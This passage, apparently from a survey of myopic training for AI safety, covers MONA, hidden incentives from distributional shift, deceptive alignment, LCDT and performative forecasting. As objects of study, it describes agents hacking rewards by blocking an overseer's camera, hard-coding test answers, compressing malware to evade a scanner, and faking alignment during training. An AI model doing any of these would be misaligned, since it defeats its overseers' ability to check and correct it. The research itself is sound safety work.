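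The grid is small enough for the researchers to calculate the best policy for any horizon. With a horizon of one step, the agent did not learn to block the camera, but with a long enough horizon it did. When they added random errors to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they could still find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. MONA also removed the habit of blocking the camera from a neural network that began training with it. So the method can succeed even if the agent discovers the hack, because it changes which behaviour training reinforces.

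The overseer in Camera Dropbox is idealised. The researchers solved the task under a corrected reward, which gave +1 for the first box and −1 for any other, and calculated how well that solution would do from each position to produce the overseer's scores. A designer who could write down the corrected reward could train on it directly. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the horizon, but it doesn't show that a realistic overseer would be good enough.

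Farquhar and colleagues also report an environment that gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to agree on a winner and keep prices very low. The bidders sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA depends critically on approval ignoring later events, as Farquhar and colleagues showed by relaxing this assumption in the loan task. They passed each rewritten application to a frozen model, one that training did not change, and let it make the decision. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the rewriting. Training still optimised one step at a time, but the agent again learned to pass on nationality, and the test with altered applications confirmed that this affected the decisions.

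The failure occurs because the approval now depends on the frozen model's decision, which comes after the agent has acted. In the causal diagram, a path therefore runs from the action through a later event to a utility node. Setting γ = 0 removes the agent's reason to cooperate with its own later self, but the agent can still gain by cooperating with another model. The forecaster that causes a bank run has the same kind of incentive, because a later event determines the reward for its present answer.

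Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They used the second in their main experiments and expect it will often be the right choice.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Very safe, but excludes plans that the overseer could not carry out |
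| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Approves an action only if the overseer can see why it helps |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or for real | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary training |
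| Lets the agent finish the task for real and scores the result | Equivalent to ordinary training |

Even an overseer who only imagines the future can reward a multi-step hack. Filan described an objection by the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system is writing a book that will turn out to be propaganda. After the first paragraph, the overseer foresees a book that will sell well, does not notice the propaganda and approves. Lindner agreed that such a policy could earn the highest possible score, but he thought training was unlikely to produce it, because the first steps towards a hack usually look strange to a person and so earn less approval than normal work.

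Filan concluded that the risk comes from an overseer with a middling amount of knowledge, who can predict the good result but can't see what is wrong with the route to it. With less knowledge, the overseer would have no reason to approve, and with more, they would object. Lindner thought this middling case unlikely when a person simply thinks ahead, but accepted that a prediction market could create it. In Filan's other example, an AI system delegates work to a company, and the overseer can tell that the company will pursue its target but not how. Lindner said that approval signals have to avoid this problem and that the team had no general method for doing so.

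### A learned overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer with one that learns from examples. This overseer consists of two simple classifiers, which estimate how likely an action is to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it is to be part of hacking. The approval is the first estimate minus the second.

For comparison, Heath used results that Farquhar and colleagues had released from their own neural-network runs. These figures confirm the original experiment's findings but do not come from a new run.

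| | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect overseer | MONA, best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The agent with the learned overseer never hacked the reward but usually failed at the task. It had about 1/650 of the training, so its poor performance may have little to do with the overseer. Its lack of hacking is also hard to interpret because, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might make it competent or lead it to hack. Most settings also had only one run.

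As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of MONA on a larger language model. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them. When the project began, language-model agents did not try enough sensible strategies for training over many steps to work, though by mid-2025 he expected this to be much easier. The language-model evidence for MONA therefore comes entirely from two-step tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which studies another remedy, also leaves training over several turns to future work, and suggests that hacking may become more pronounced when a model can spread it over a sequence of actions.

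### The cost in capability

In theory, a myopic agent loses no performance if its overseer is good enough. Suppose the approval for an action equals the total reward that the best possible policy would earn afterwards. Then rᴵ + rᴬ is the full value of the action, and choosing the action with the highest value at each step gives an optimal policy. If the approval instead equals what an expert would earn afterwards, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that the agent earns at least as much as the expert, so MONA can do better than imitation.

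Farquhar and colleagues present the optimality result as proof that MONA can, in principle, solve any task, where "optimal" means optimal under the reward as the designer wrote it. If that reward is flawed, the optimal policy may be a hack, and approval that predicted reward perfectly would lead the agent to it. MONA's safety therefore depends on an overseer who does not give credit for plans that no person understands, but withholding that credit can also reduce the agent's performance.

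The MONA paper gives the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move at first looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because human overseers would not have foreseen its value. In Go this would only be a drawback, since the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is flawed, a high-scoring plan that people don't understand could be a discovery or a hack, and they may be unable to tell which.

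Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated the loss in performance. Commentators found the move unusual but did not dismiss it. He suggested training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement of positions and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner welcomed the idea and was optimistic about the result, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they would never have thought of. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, so the size of the loss is unknown.

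In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They expect monitoring to become inadequate once systems can learn to evade it. In their example, an agent learns to make money by sending malicious software, which a scanner detects. If the developers then penalise detected malware in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, keeping the profit without the penalty. MONA would reward compression only if the overseer thought compressed code looked better.

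### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA still allows reward hacking within a single step. In the coding experiment, the agent could pass even good tests by writing a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. It sometimes did this, and the researchers relied on a length penalty to discourage it.

A model can learn to hack its reward even when it is trained on one step at a time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training in which a language model writes one response at a time and a reward model, which is another AI model, scores it. The scores kept rising, while performance on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. When trained on whole conversations instead, the language model exploited the same patterns, such as asking several questions at once. The experiments did not include MONA,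 but a shorter horizon would not remove hacks that already appear in single-response training.

Developers therefore have to choose the length of a step carefully. A step could be one reply in a conversation or an hour of independent work. A longer step gives the system room to find better strategies, but it can also contain an entire hack. Lindner recommended the longest step in which the system could neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan that people could not recover from. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the safe length could be very restrictive for a system far more capable than people, and they do not know how short it would have to be.

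Developers could also let training count the rewards from a few steps ahead instead of one. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon generally brought better performance and more hacking. This pattern does not always hold. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The one-step agent is lucky, because the option that looks best immediately is also best in the end.

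Luck can also work against safety. If the first move of a hack happens to earn a high reward for other reasons, a myopic agent will make it without planning the rest. The remaining moves may then fall within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cannot prove that myopic training rules out even a particular class of hacks, although they consider such accidents unlikely and much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. Theorem 3.1 also does not rule out a system carrying out multi-step hacks in pursuit of goals that training did not reward.

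## Whether myopic training produces a myopic agent

MONA's theorem describes the incentives that training creates, but the trained system may not match them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presented the first published tests of whether a learning algorithm stays as short-sighted as its designer intended.

Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a learning system changes the data it will receive later. Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how well it predicts readers' clicks. The recommender could raise its score by predicting better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" from a learner if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, however long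 it trained. Myopia ought to hide the incentive to change future data, because the benefit arrives only later.

### A dilemma against one's past self

In their main test, a learner repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent's move is the learner's own previous action. The rewards are:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
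| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so an agent that plans ahead cooperates when γ is above one half. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, even though constant defection earns −1/2 per step and constant cooperation earns 0. Cooperation stands for investing in one's own future circumstances, which the designer wants a myopic learner not to do, so a learner passes the test by defecting.

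The basic learner was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. It passed the test when Krueger and colleagues trained it at γ = 0 with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely.

They then added an outer loop, population-based training, which compares whole learners instead of single actions. Many learners run side by side. After every T steps, the outer loop scores each learner on its latest reward, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly varies the learners' learning rates. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same, but large populations now often failed the test. Failures became more common with more learners and with smaller T.

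The rewards suggest why. A learner that nearly always cooperates earns about 0 at the step that counts, while one that nearly always defects earns about −1/2. The outer loop therefore tends to copy cooperators, even though cooperating at any step lowers the reward for that step.

An outer loop that works over several steps has a longer horizon than the learners inside it, which could explain why they failed. But learners also failed at T = 1, where this explanation does not apply. Krueger and colleagues suspected that correlation also contributed, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is now receiving the benefit. To test the two explanations separately, they first used REINFORCE as the outer loop, to maximise total reward over the last T steps, and cooperation appeared only for T above 1. They then removed the outer loop and tried Q-learning, which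 keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. With γ = 0, Q-learning still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

If both previous actions were equally common, Q-learning would estimate 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and so would defect. But the learner tends to repeat its previous action, so it mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. The two estimates can then stay close enough for cooperation to persist.

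This is a problem for a designer who sets γ = 0 in the code and still gets the behaviour of a far-sighted agent. But these learners were far too simple to have plans, so the experiment demonstrates far-sighted behaviour without far-sighted goals. Such behaviour is a problem even without the goals when, for example, a recommender drives readers away. Whether a more capable system would also acquire the goals is a separate question.

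### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Several learners take turns in several copies of the environment, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperation then improves a rival's score, which makes the outer loop less likely to copy the cooperator. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and T = 1.

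A second test used predictions instead of rewards. The learner guessed two random numbers, each averaging zero. If it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other became exactly predictable next time. Learners passed under ordinary training but could fail under population-based training, and swapping again helped.

Swapping did not work well in a more elaborate simulation of a news site, where showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked the top story. Recommenders with an outer loop predicted clicks more accurately than ordinary recommenders and changed both the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. They also caused more change than equally accurate ordinary ones, but only above 60% accuracy, so the problem did not appear in weak learners.

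The 2023 essay *Non-myopia stories* points out that engineers also act as an outer loop when they try several training set-ups and keep the one that performs best. It describes this selection as fairly weak and leaves open whether it could make a system non-myopic. A developer using MONA would face the same uncertainty if they chose between finished systems by their total reward over whole tasks.

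### Tests on language models

There is less evidence from language models, partly because it is hard to say what would count as evidence. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose correctly between "a" and "an", it has to anticipate whether the next word is "tiger" or "orangutan". This foresight helps it predict the current token, so it is compatible with myopia unless the model also sacrifices accuracy on that token to improve accuracy on later ones.

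Murphy and a co-author expected non-myopia in models fine-tuned on human feedback, because that training scores whole replies rather than single tokens. They ran an initial experiment on "steering" in fine-tuned models, but steering alone does not show that a model is non-myopic. Suppose a model has to choose at random between options A and B, and the full text of A ends in an insult. If the model avoids A, it may just be predicting what a polite assistant would choose. The evidence for non-myopia would be stronger if the model avoided A more often when it had to write out the full text than when it could answer with the letter. Even then, a sceptic could say that the model had learned to predict a character who plans ahead.

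The dilemma test is similarly difficult to apply to a finished language model, because the test evaluates learning algorithms and the model has already learned. If a researcher describes the dilemma in a prompt and the model cooperates, it may be imitating a cooperative person. Fine-tuning the model on the dilemma at γ = 0 would be a fairer test, and cooperation after fine-tuning would be more worrying.

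Researchers can also adjust myopia directly through *activation steering*, which derives a vector from a model's internal activity on examples of some behaviour, then adds or subtracts that vector while the model runs. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) reports using this to make language models more or less myopic. This could help correct a model, but a change in its output does not show which goals its training produced.

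### Other routes to far-sightedness

*Non-myopia stories* describes several more ways a system could come to care about what happens after its training episode. Its running example is an AI system that collects stamps and receives a reward each evening for that day's stamps.

The system might imitate someone far-sighted. A language model imitating a particular business owner will reproduce that person's long-term plans, and it may slip into such a character during a task its developers trained it on myopically. The essay cites jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) as evidence that models sometimes follow the logic of a text rather than their later training.

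Long-term goals may also be simpler than short-term ones. "Maximise stamps" is a shorter instruction than "maximise stamps until 11:59 pm today", and training may favour whatever is simplest to represent. If nothing done today affects tomorrow's stamps, both goals produce the same behaviour, so the rewards don't favour either one. But a goal that is short in English may not be simple for a neural network to represent, and the daily goal might be easier for a network that has only dealt with single days.

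Cooperation between copies is a stranger route, because an agent that cares only about its own episode can behave as though it cared about the next. In the button test from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing gives the agent +1 now and the next episode's agent −10. The agent might reason that its predecessor was almost identical and so made the same choice. If it refrains, it can infer that its predecessor refrained too. It gives up 1 but expects to have avoided a loss of 10, so refraining looks better by 9. Philosophers call this reasoning superrationality.

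*Open Problems with Myopia* gets a similar result from an agent that is unsure when it exists. Suppose the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is one of them has a myopic reason not to press it. A system that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might likewise behave well in case the choice affects its present situation.

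Training pushes against these bargains. An agent that refrains from pressing gets less reward in that episode than one that presses, so gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to improve its score, makes refraining less likely. *Non-myopia stories* notes that this pressure disappears once training ends.

The other proposed remedy is a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would always defect against its copies and never doubt which agent it is. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects, comes close, but an agent using it would often do better by rewriting itself to cooperate with its copies. An agent with γ = 0 would do this only if the rewrite increased its reward within the same step, which removes many of these cases but perhaps not all.

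### Deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned system has a goal that its trainers did not intend, and behaves well in training so that training will not change that goal. It pursues the goal openly once it is safe to do so. This requires giving up something now to gain something later, which a myopic system has no reason to do.

Hubinger argues that training could create the far-sightedness that deception needs, and *Non-myopia stories* applies his argument to the stamp collector. Suppose the system has come to want only blue stamps, and only today. It passes up other stamps and gets a reward of, say, 60 a day out of a possible 100. If it wanted blue stamps on all future days too, it would have a reason to collect every colour during training, so that training would not change its goal. Its reward would then be 100. Gradient descent could lengthen the system's horizon because a longer horizon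 raises the reward for a single day.

Gradient descent could also raise the reward by correcting the goal from blue stamps to all stamps. Hubinger's argument depends on a longer horizon being an easier change to make than a corrected goal. That is plausible if the intended goal is complicated, such as helping an operator in many different ways, but nobody has measured which change is easier.

Small steps towards the change also have to improve the agent's performance in training. In the two-action example, raising γ from 0 to 0.4 made no difference to the agent's choice, so a training process that made only small changes would not have favoured raising it. A real network's behaviour may change more smoothly than this. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes another consideration against deceptive systems, the extra reasoning they require. A deceptive system has to work out that it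 should play along with training, whereas a system that simply seeks reward can get on with the task.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments against myopic training* raises an objection that applies directly to MONA. An overseer who approves actions for their long-term promise has to work out the consequences of each plan, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the system discovers them by trial and error. Ngo thinks this extra burden brings no major benefit, partly because myopic training need not lead to myopic thinking.

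He also argues that a reward for a single step can teach a system to pursue distant results. *Non-myopia stories* gives a version in which an AI system adds features to a company's software, and a programmer scores each one after it is added by guessing how many users it will attract. The system learns to predict how many users each possible feature would attract and to choose the one with the highest prediction. The rewards are immediate, but the system now chooses actions by their predicted effects long after the episode.

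*Non-myopia stories* concludes that this system has non-myopic goals, but that is slightly premature. The system might be predicting user growth only because the programmer's score depends on it. A system that wants a high score and one that wants users will behave differently when the programmer is wrong. The first will add a useless feature that impresses the programmer. The second will not, and may have a reason to mislead the programmer about a feature it expects to work. If the programmer's guesses are good, the two will behave almost identically in training.

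A defender of myopic training can concede much of this and still value the training for a benefit that does not depend on the trained system being myopic. A small mistake in an outcome-based reward can give a catastrophic strategy a high reward, whereas an overseer, as in MONA, is less likely to approve a step that looks terrible.

### Far-sighted work from a short-sighted system

If training did produce a truly myopic agent, it might be too limited to be useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, raised this objection in a discussion with Hubinger. His example of a task important enough to justify building advanced AI was designing a nanosystem, a working machine on a molecular scale. Its parts must work together for hours or days, so the system designing it has to reason about distant effects. He thought that short-sighted components would not change this, just as it doesn't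 matter that a transistor has no model of the future.

Hubinger, writing as evhub (2021), replied in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* that the agent he has in mind can reason about the distant future as much as it needs to, but its goal must concern only its own output. His example is an agent that tries to give the answer that HCH would give. HCH is an imaginary organisation in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. To match HCH's answer, the agent may have to think about the nanosystem's whole lifetime. But it chooses the design because HCH would choose it, not because of what the design will do.

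A commenter called dxu, arguing from what they took to be Yudkowsky's position, presented Hubinger with a dilemma. Either the agent fails to copy the part of HCH that does the useful long-term planning, or it copies HCH completely, including any tendency to deceive. On this view, deception and good planning come from the same kind of reasoning, so a simple filter such as myopia cannot remove the deception and keep the planning.

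Hubinger agreed that an agent imitating something deceptive would be deceptive, and answered that developers should have the agent imitate something honest. An efficient imitation of HCH would be valuable because running HCH itself would need far too many people. Edouard Harris, another participant, restated the argument using an agent that copies a trustworthy man called Bob. The agent is safe because Bob is trustworthy, and myopia only keeps the copying process from adding new reasons to deceive.

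Harris's version of the claim is clearer and narrower. Myopia protects against one source of deception, and developers have to address the others through their choice of what the agent imitates. Hubinger thought that imitating HCH would probably not be powerful enough, and suggested a stronger objective, in which the agent outputs the hypothesis that HCH would consider most probable given the evidence. But the further developers move from imitation, the less they can rely on the honesty of what the agent copies.

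When dxu asked in what sense such an agent was still myopic, Hubinger answered that it was non-deceptive, "which is the only sense that we actually care about". Non-deception is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't work as a definition of myopia, because one could then no longer use an agent's myopia as a reason to expect honesty.

### LCDT

LCDT is a decision rule that defines myopia more precisely. An agent that follows it assumes that its choice cannot affect the decisions of any other agent, including its own future self. It reasons about all other causes and effects in the ordinary way.

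Suppose an AI system expects its supervisor to approve a project with probability 0.9 after a flattering report and 0.6 after an honest one. Before choosing, it assigns equal probability to writing each report, so its overall estimate of approval is 0.75. Under LCDT, it uses 0.75 for both reports, so it expects no benefit from flattery. It also expects no benefit from behaving well now so that its future self can act freely, because it treats its future self's decisions as fixed.

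Such an agent could still imitate HCH. The people in HCH would give the same answer whatever the agent did, so the agent can predict their decisions without assuming it influences them. Hubinger says LCDT also prevents bargains between copies, self-modification into a different kind of agent, and the creation of far-sighted helpers. He regards LCDT as proof that an agent that "just imitates HCH" is possible.

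He does not expect to use LCDT, though. It requires a definition of "agent", which makes it more complicated than he would like, and he expects a more natural kind of myopic agent to replace it. The definition also has to be right in every case that matters. It is unclear whether a company or a program that selects the news people read counts as an agent. If the system does not classify the program as an agent, it still has an incentive to manipulate the program.

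Another objection is that LCDT's central assumption is false, since people do react to what an AI system does. An LCDT agent would see no point in warning a pedestrian or asking a question, because it believes the other person will do the same thing regardless. This hardly matters for an agent that only tries to match an answer, but it would severely limit one whose task depended on working with people. Despite its false belief, the agent could also still influence people by accident. For instance, it could mislead the supervisor by imitating someone who flatters.

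LCDT also leaves the original problem unsolved. A theorist can write LCDT into an algorithm, as with BoMAI's objective, but nobody has shown that rewarding a neural network for near-term results would teach it to reason this way.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Hubinger's imitator needs a detailed model of the world, although one might expect a myopic agent to work without such a model and to be safer without it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems that seem at first to support this expectation.

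They define a world-model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the probabilities that taking a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. They assume that the agent can fully observe the environment, that the environment has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal made up of sub-goals, such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger". The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth.

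Theorem 1 concerns an agent that can handle any goal up to depth n, where n is more than 1. Its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, so δ is a kind of regret, with 0 meaning optimal and 1 meaning no guarantee at all. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

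The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often pushing a certain door opens it, and the true probability is 0.3. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet either by first pressing a red button and then opening the door at most k times in 100 pushes, or by first pressing a blue button and then opening it more than k times. The agent's choice of button shows which result it is more likely to achieve. For small k, an optimal agent presses blue. As the experimenter raises k, the agent switches to red at k = 30, the median number of openings, so the experimenter estimates the probability at about 0.3.

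Each push uses two sub-goals and the button uses one, so this goal has a depth of 201. The bound guarantees an error of at most about 0.046 for an optimal agent, or 0.065 for one with δ = 0.5. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs about ten times the depth to give the same guarantee as an optimal one. The bound is less informative for rare events, because at the same depth a transition with a probability of 0.001 could have an error three times as large as that probability.

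Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered a good model.

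Theorem 2 covers an optimal myopic agent, one that always makes the best choice for goals it must reach immediately after its first action. Given only this agent's choices, any individual transition probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

To see why, suppose red and blue are equally likely to open a door at the next step. Either choice is then optimal, whether the shared probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so an observer cannot infer the probability from the agent's choices. The same reasoning applies to the whole environment, because any set of choices is optimal if all actions have the same effects. An observer can still infer how actions rank. If an optimal agent picks red, then red is at least as likely as blue to open the door, but the observer cannot tell how likely either is.

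Richens and colleagues conclude that myopic agents do not need to learn a world-model, but a myopic agent may still have one. For example, one agent might calculate every probability exactly and choose the best action, while another might look up the best action in a list. If they make the same choices, Theorem 2 applies to both, although only the first has a world-model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what an agent knows, and that examining the agent's internal activity may reveal knowledge that its choices do not.

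The theorem also uses the strictest sense of myopia, so it does not apply to BoMAI, which plans with explicit world-models. A network trained with MONA looks one step ahead, but it may have to predict an overseer's opinion of a long plan, which a detailed model of the world would help it do.

This limits what developers can learn from testing a system on one-step tasks. Even perfect performance would not show whether the system knows enough to carry out a long plan if it acquired a long-term goal. If a system is good at long tasks, Theorem 1 guarantees that an inspector with enough access could extract an accurate model of the system's environment. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a myopic system, so the inspector would have to examine its internals.

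## Forecasters that ignore their own influence

Even a forecaster with γ = 0 can have a reason to cause a bank run, unless it also chooses its forecast as if the forecast had no effect on the world. Statisticians have studied how to reward forecasters since the 1950s, mostly assuming that forecasts have no such effect. More recent work measures the problems that arise when forecasts do affect the world.

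### Why honesty normally pays

A scoring rule turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a reward or a loss. The rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better than by reporting its real belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, also called the quadratic score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, its loss is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

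q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures inaccuracy and is zero only when p = q. The second measures how unpredictable the event is and does not contain p, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The only optimal report is therefore the honest one. The logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Developers train language models to minimise the negative of this score.

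This proof treats q as a constant. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that explicitly states the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event.

### A forecast that changes the odds

Suppose publishing a forecast p makes the event happen with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The forecaster then controls both terms of its expected loss.

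| Forecast p | Resulting probability q | Inaccuracy (p − q)² | Unpredictability q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The fixed-point forecast, the only one that is still accurate after people react to it, is 0.6. But the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 1. A forecaster that minimises its loss therefore reports that the event is certain, even though this report makes it only 80% likely. Moving from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.04 to the loss through inaccuracy but removes 0.08 by making the event more predictable. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for false certainty has no upper limit, so the exaggeration is smaller. The best report is then about 0.82, which gives the event a probability of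 about 0.71.

A forecaster that takes the probability as given behaves differently. If it starts at 0.5, it finds that the event happens 55% of the time and changes its forecast to 0.55. This raises the probability to 0.575, so it forecasts 0.575 next, and then 0.5875. Each update halves the remaining distance to 0.6.

The two forecasters can move in opposite directions from the same forecast. At a forecast of 0.8, the event has a probability of 0.7, so a forecaster that treats 0.7 as fixed lowers its report, while one that accounts for its influence raises it. In training code, a stop-gradient on q makes the forecaster treat the probability as fixed, which is why Demski considers stop-gradients related to myopia.

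### How large the error can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the example is typical. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a situation with exactly one fixed point in which some other report scores better. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if the relation between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random, an optimal report strictly between the extremes has zero probability of being a fixed point.

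The table's two middle columns show why. Near a fixed point, a small misreport adds almost no inaccuracy, because the inaccuracy term is the square of a small number, while unpredictability changes at a steady rate. Raising the forecast from 0.6 to 0.61 adds 0.000025 of inaccuracy and removes about 0.001 of unpredictability.

Their upper bounds on the error depend on α, the most that the true probability can move per unit of change in the forecast. In the example, α is 0.5. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the best report differs from the resulting probability by at most α/2, which is 0.25 in the example. The actual difference there is 0.2. For the logarithmic score, the bound is about 0.22α, or 0.11, and the example reaches it. If α is below 1, the best Brier report is also within α/(2(1 − α)) of the fixed point.

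Relaxing this assumption does less damage than relaxing the one about the discount factor, where a γ of 0.02 could be enough to invalidate the result. A forecaster with almost no influence is almost honest, whatever it forecasts. But α measures the steepest response anywhere in the range of forecasts. If depositors ignore every forecast below 50% and all withdraw at 51%, α is very large even though most forecasts have no effect.

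If there are only two outcomes, a designer who knows α can reduce the forecaster's error by choosing a different scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose stakes rise exponentially with the forecast, at a rate K that the designer sets, which shrinks the error to α/K. With K = 50 in the example, the best report is 0.62 and the resulting probability is 0.61.

However, the rule penalises misreports far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. At K = 50, the penalty for a given small misreport is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. An AI system trained this way might forecast badly near one-half, and it would be absurd to pay a human expert on such a scale. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no other rule avoids the problem, because the unevenness has to grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

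With three outcomes, even this remedy fails. For any proper rule, there is some situation with influence no stronger than α in which every optimal report misses the truth by more than a certain minimum, which is proportional to α when α is small. The proof uses a forecast that is wrong in one direction and moves the true probabilities in another, towards outcomes that score higher. With only two outcomes, the probabilities can move only along a single line, so a rule can penalise every such move.

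Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 randomly generated situations with five outcomes, using the Brier score. They measured the distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities, combining the errors on all five outcomes. This distance averaged 0.10 and fell between 0.04 and 0.14 in half the cases. Their theoretical limits on it were usually much higher. The simulations used only simple linear relations, so they do not indicate how much influence a real forecaster would have.

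### Performative stability

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its current name in machine learning. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank rates a loan applicant as risky and so charges more interest, which makes the applicant more likely to default. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes the field as a search for algorithms that work well on the data their own predictions bring about.

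Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for predictions. A performatively optimal prediction has the lowest loss once its influence is taken into account, so the optimal forecast in the two-outcome example is 1. A performatively stable prediction has the lowest loss on the outcomes it produces, with those outcomes held fixed. The stable forecast is 0.6, because the event then happens 60% of the time and no other forecast has a lower loss at that frequency. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

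The stable and optimal forecasts are closer together when the forecast has less influence on the event. If the event's probability were 0.425 + 0.25p, where p is the forecast, the stable forecast would be about 0.57 and the optimal one 0.60.

Repeated retraining does not always find a stable forecast. Suppose people work to prevent whatever they expect, so that a forecast of p makes the probability 1 − p. A forecaster that starts at 0.3 observes 0.7, forecasts 0.7 next, observes 0.3, and keeps alternating, although 0.5 would be stable. Smaller adjustments would solve this case. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data are not too sensitive to the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

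*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition on curvature. It shows that algorithms with low regret lead to performative stability, which gives the first positive results for some losses that are convex but not strongly convex. Oesterheld and colleagues show a related result for prediction markets, where the forecast ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has a small share of the market, because no single trader gains much by moving the outcome.

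Ordinary training on historical data also gives a system no practice in exploiting its influence, because past events cannot respond to a new forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the exploitation could appear anyway. A model might learn to search possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Selection between whole models could favour exploitation, as population-based training did in experiments by Krueger and colleagues. A model trained only on history might also generalise badly once it knows that people will act on its answers.

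### Honest forecasts that do harm

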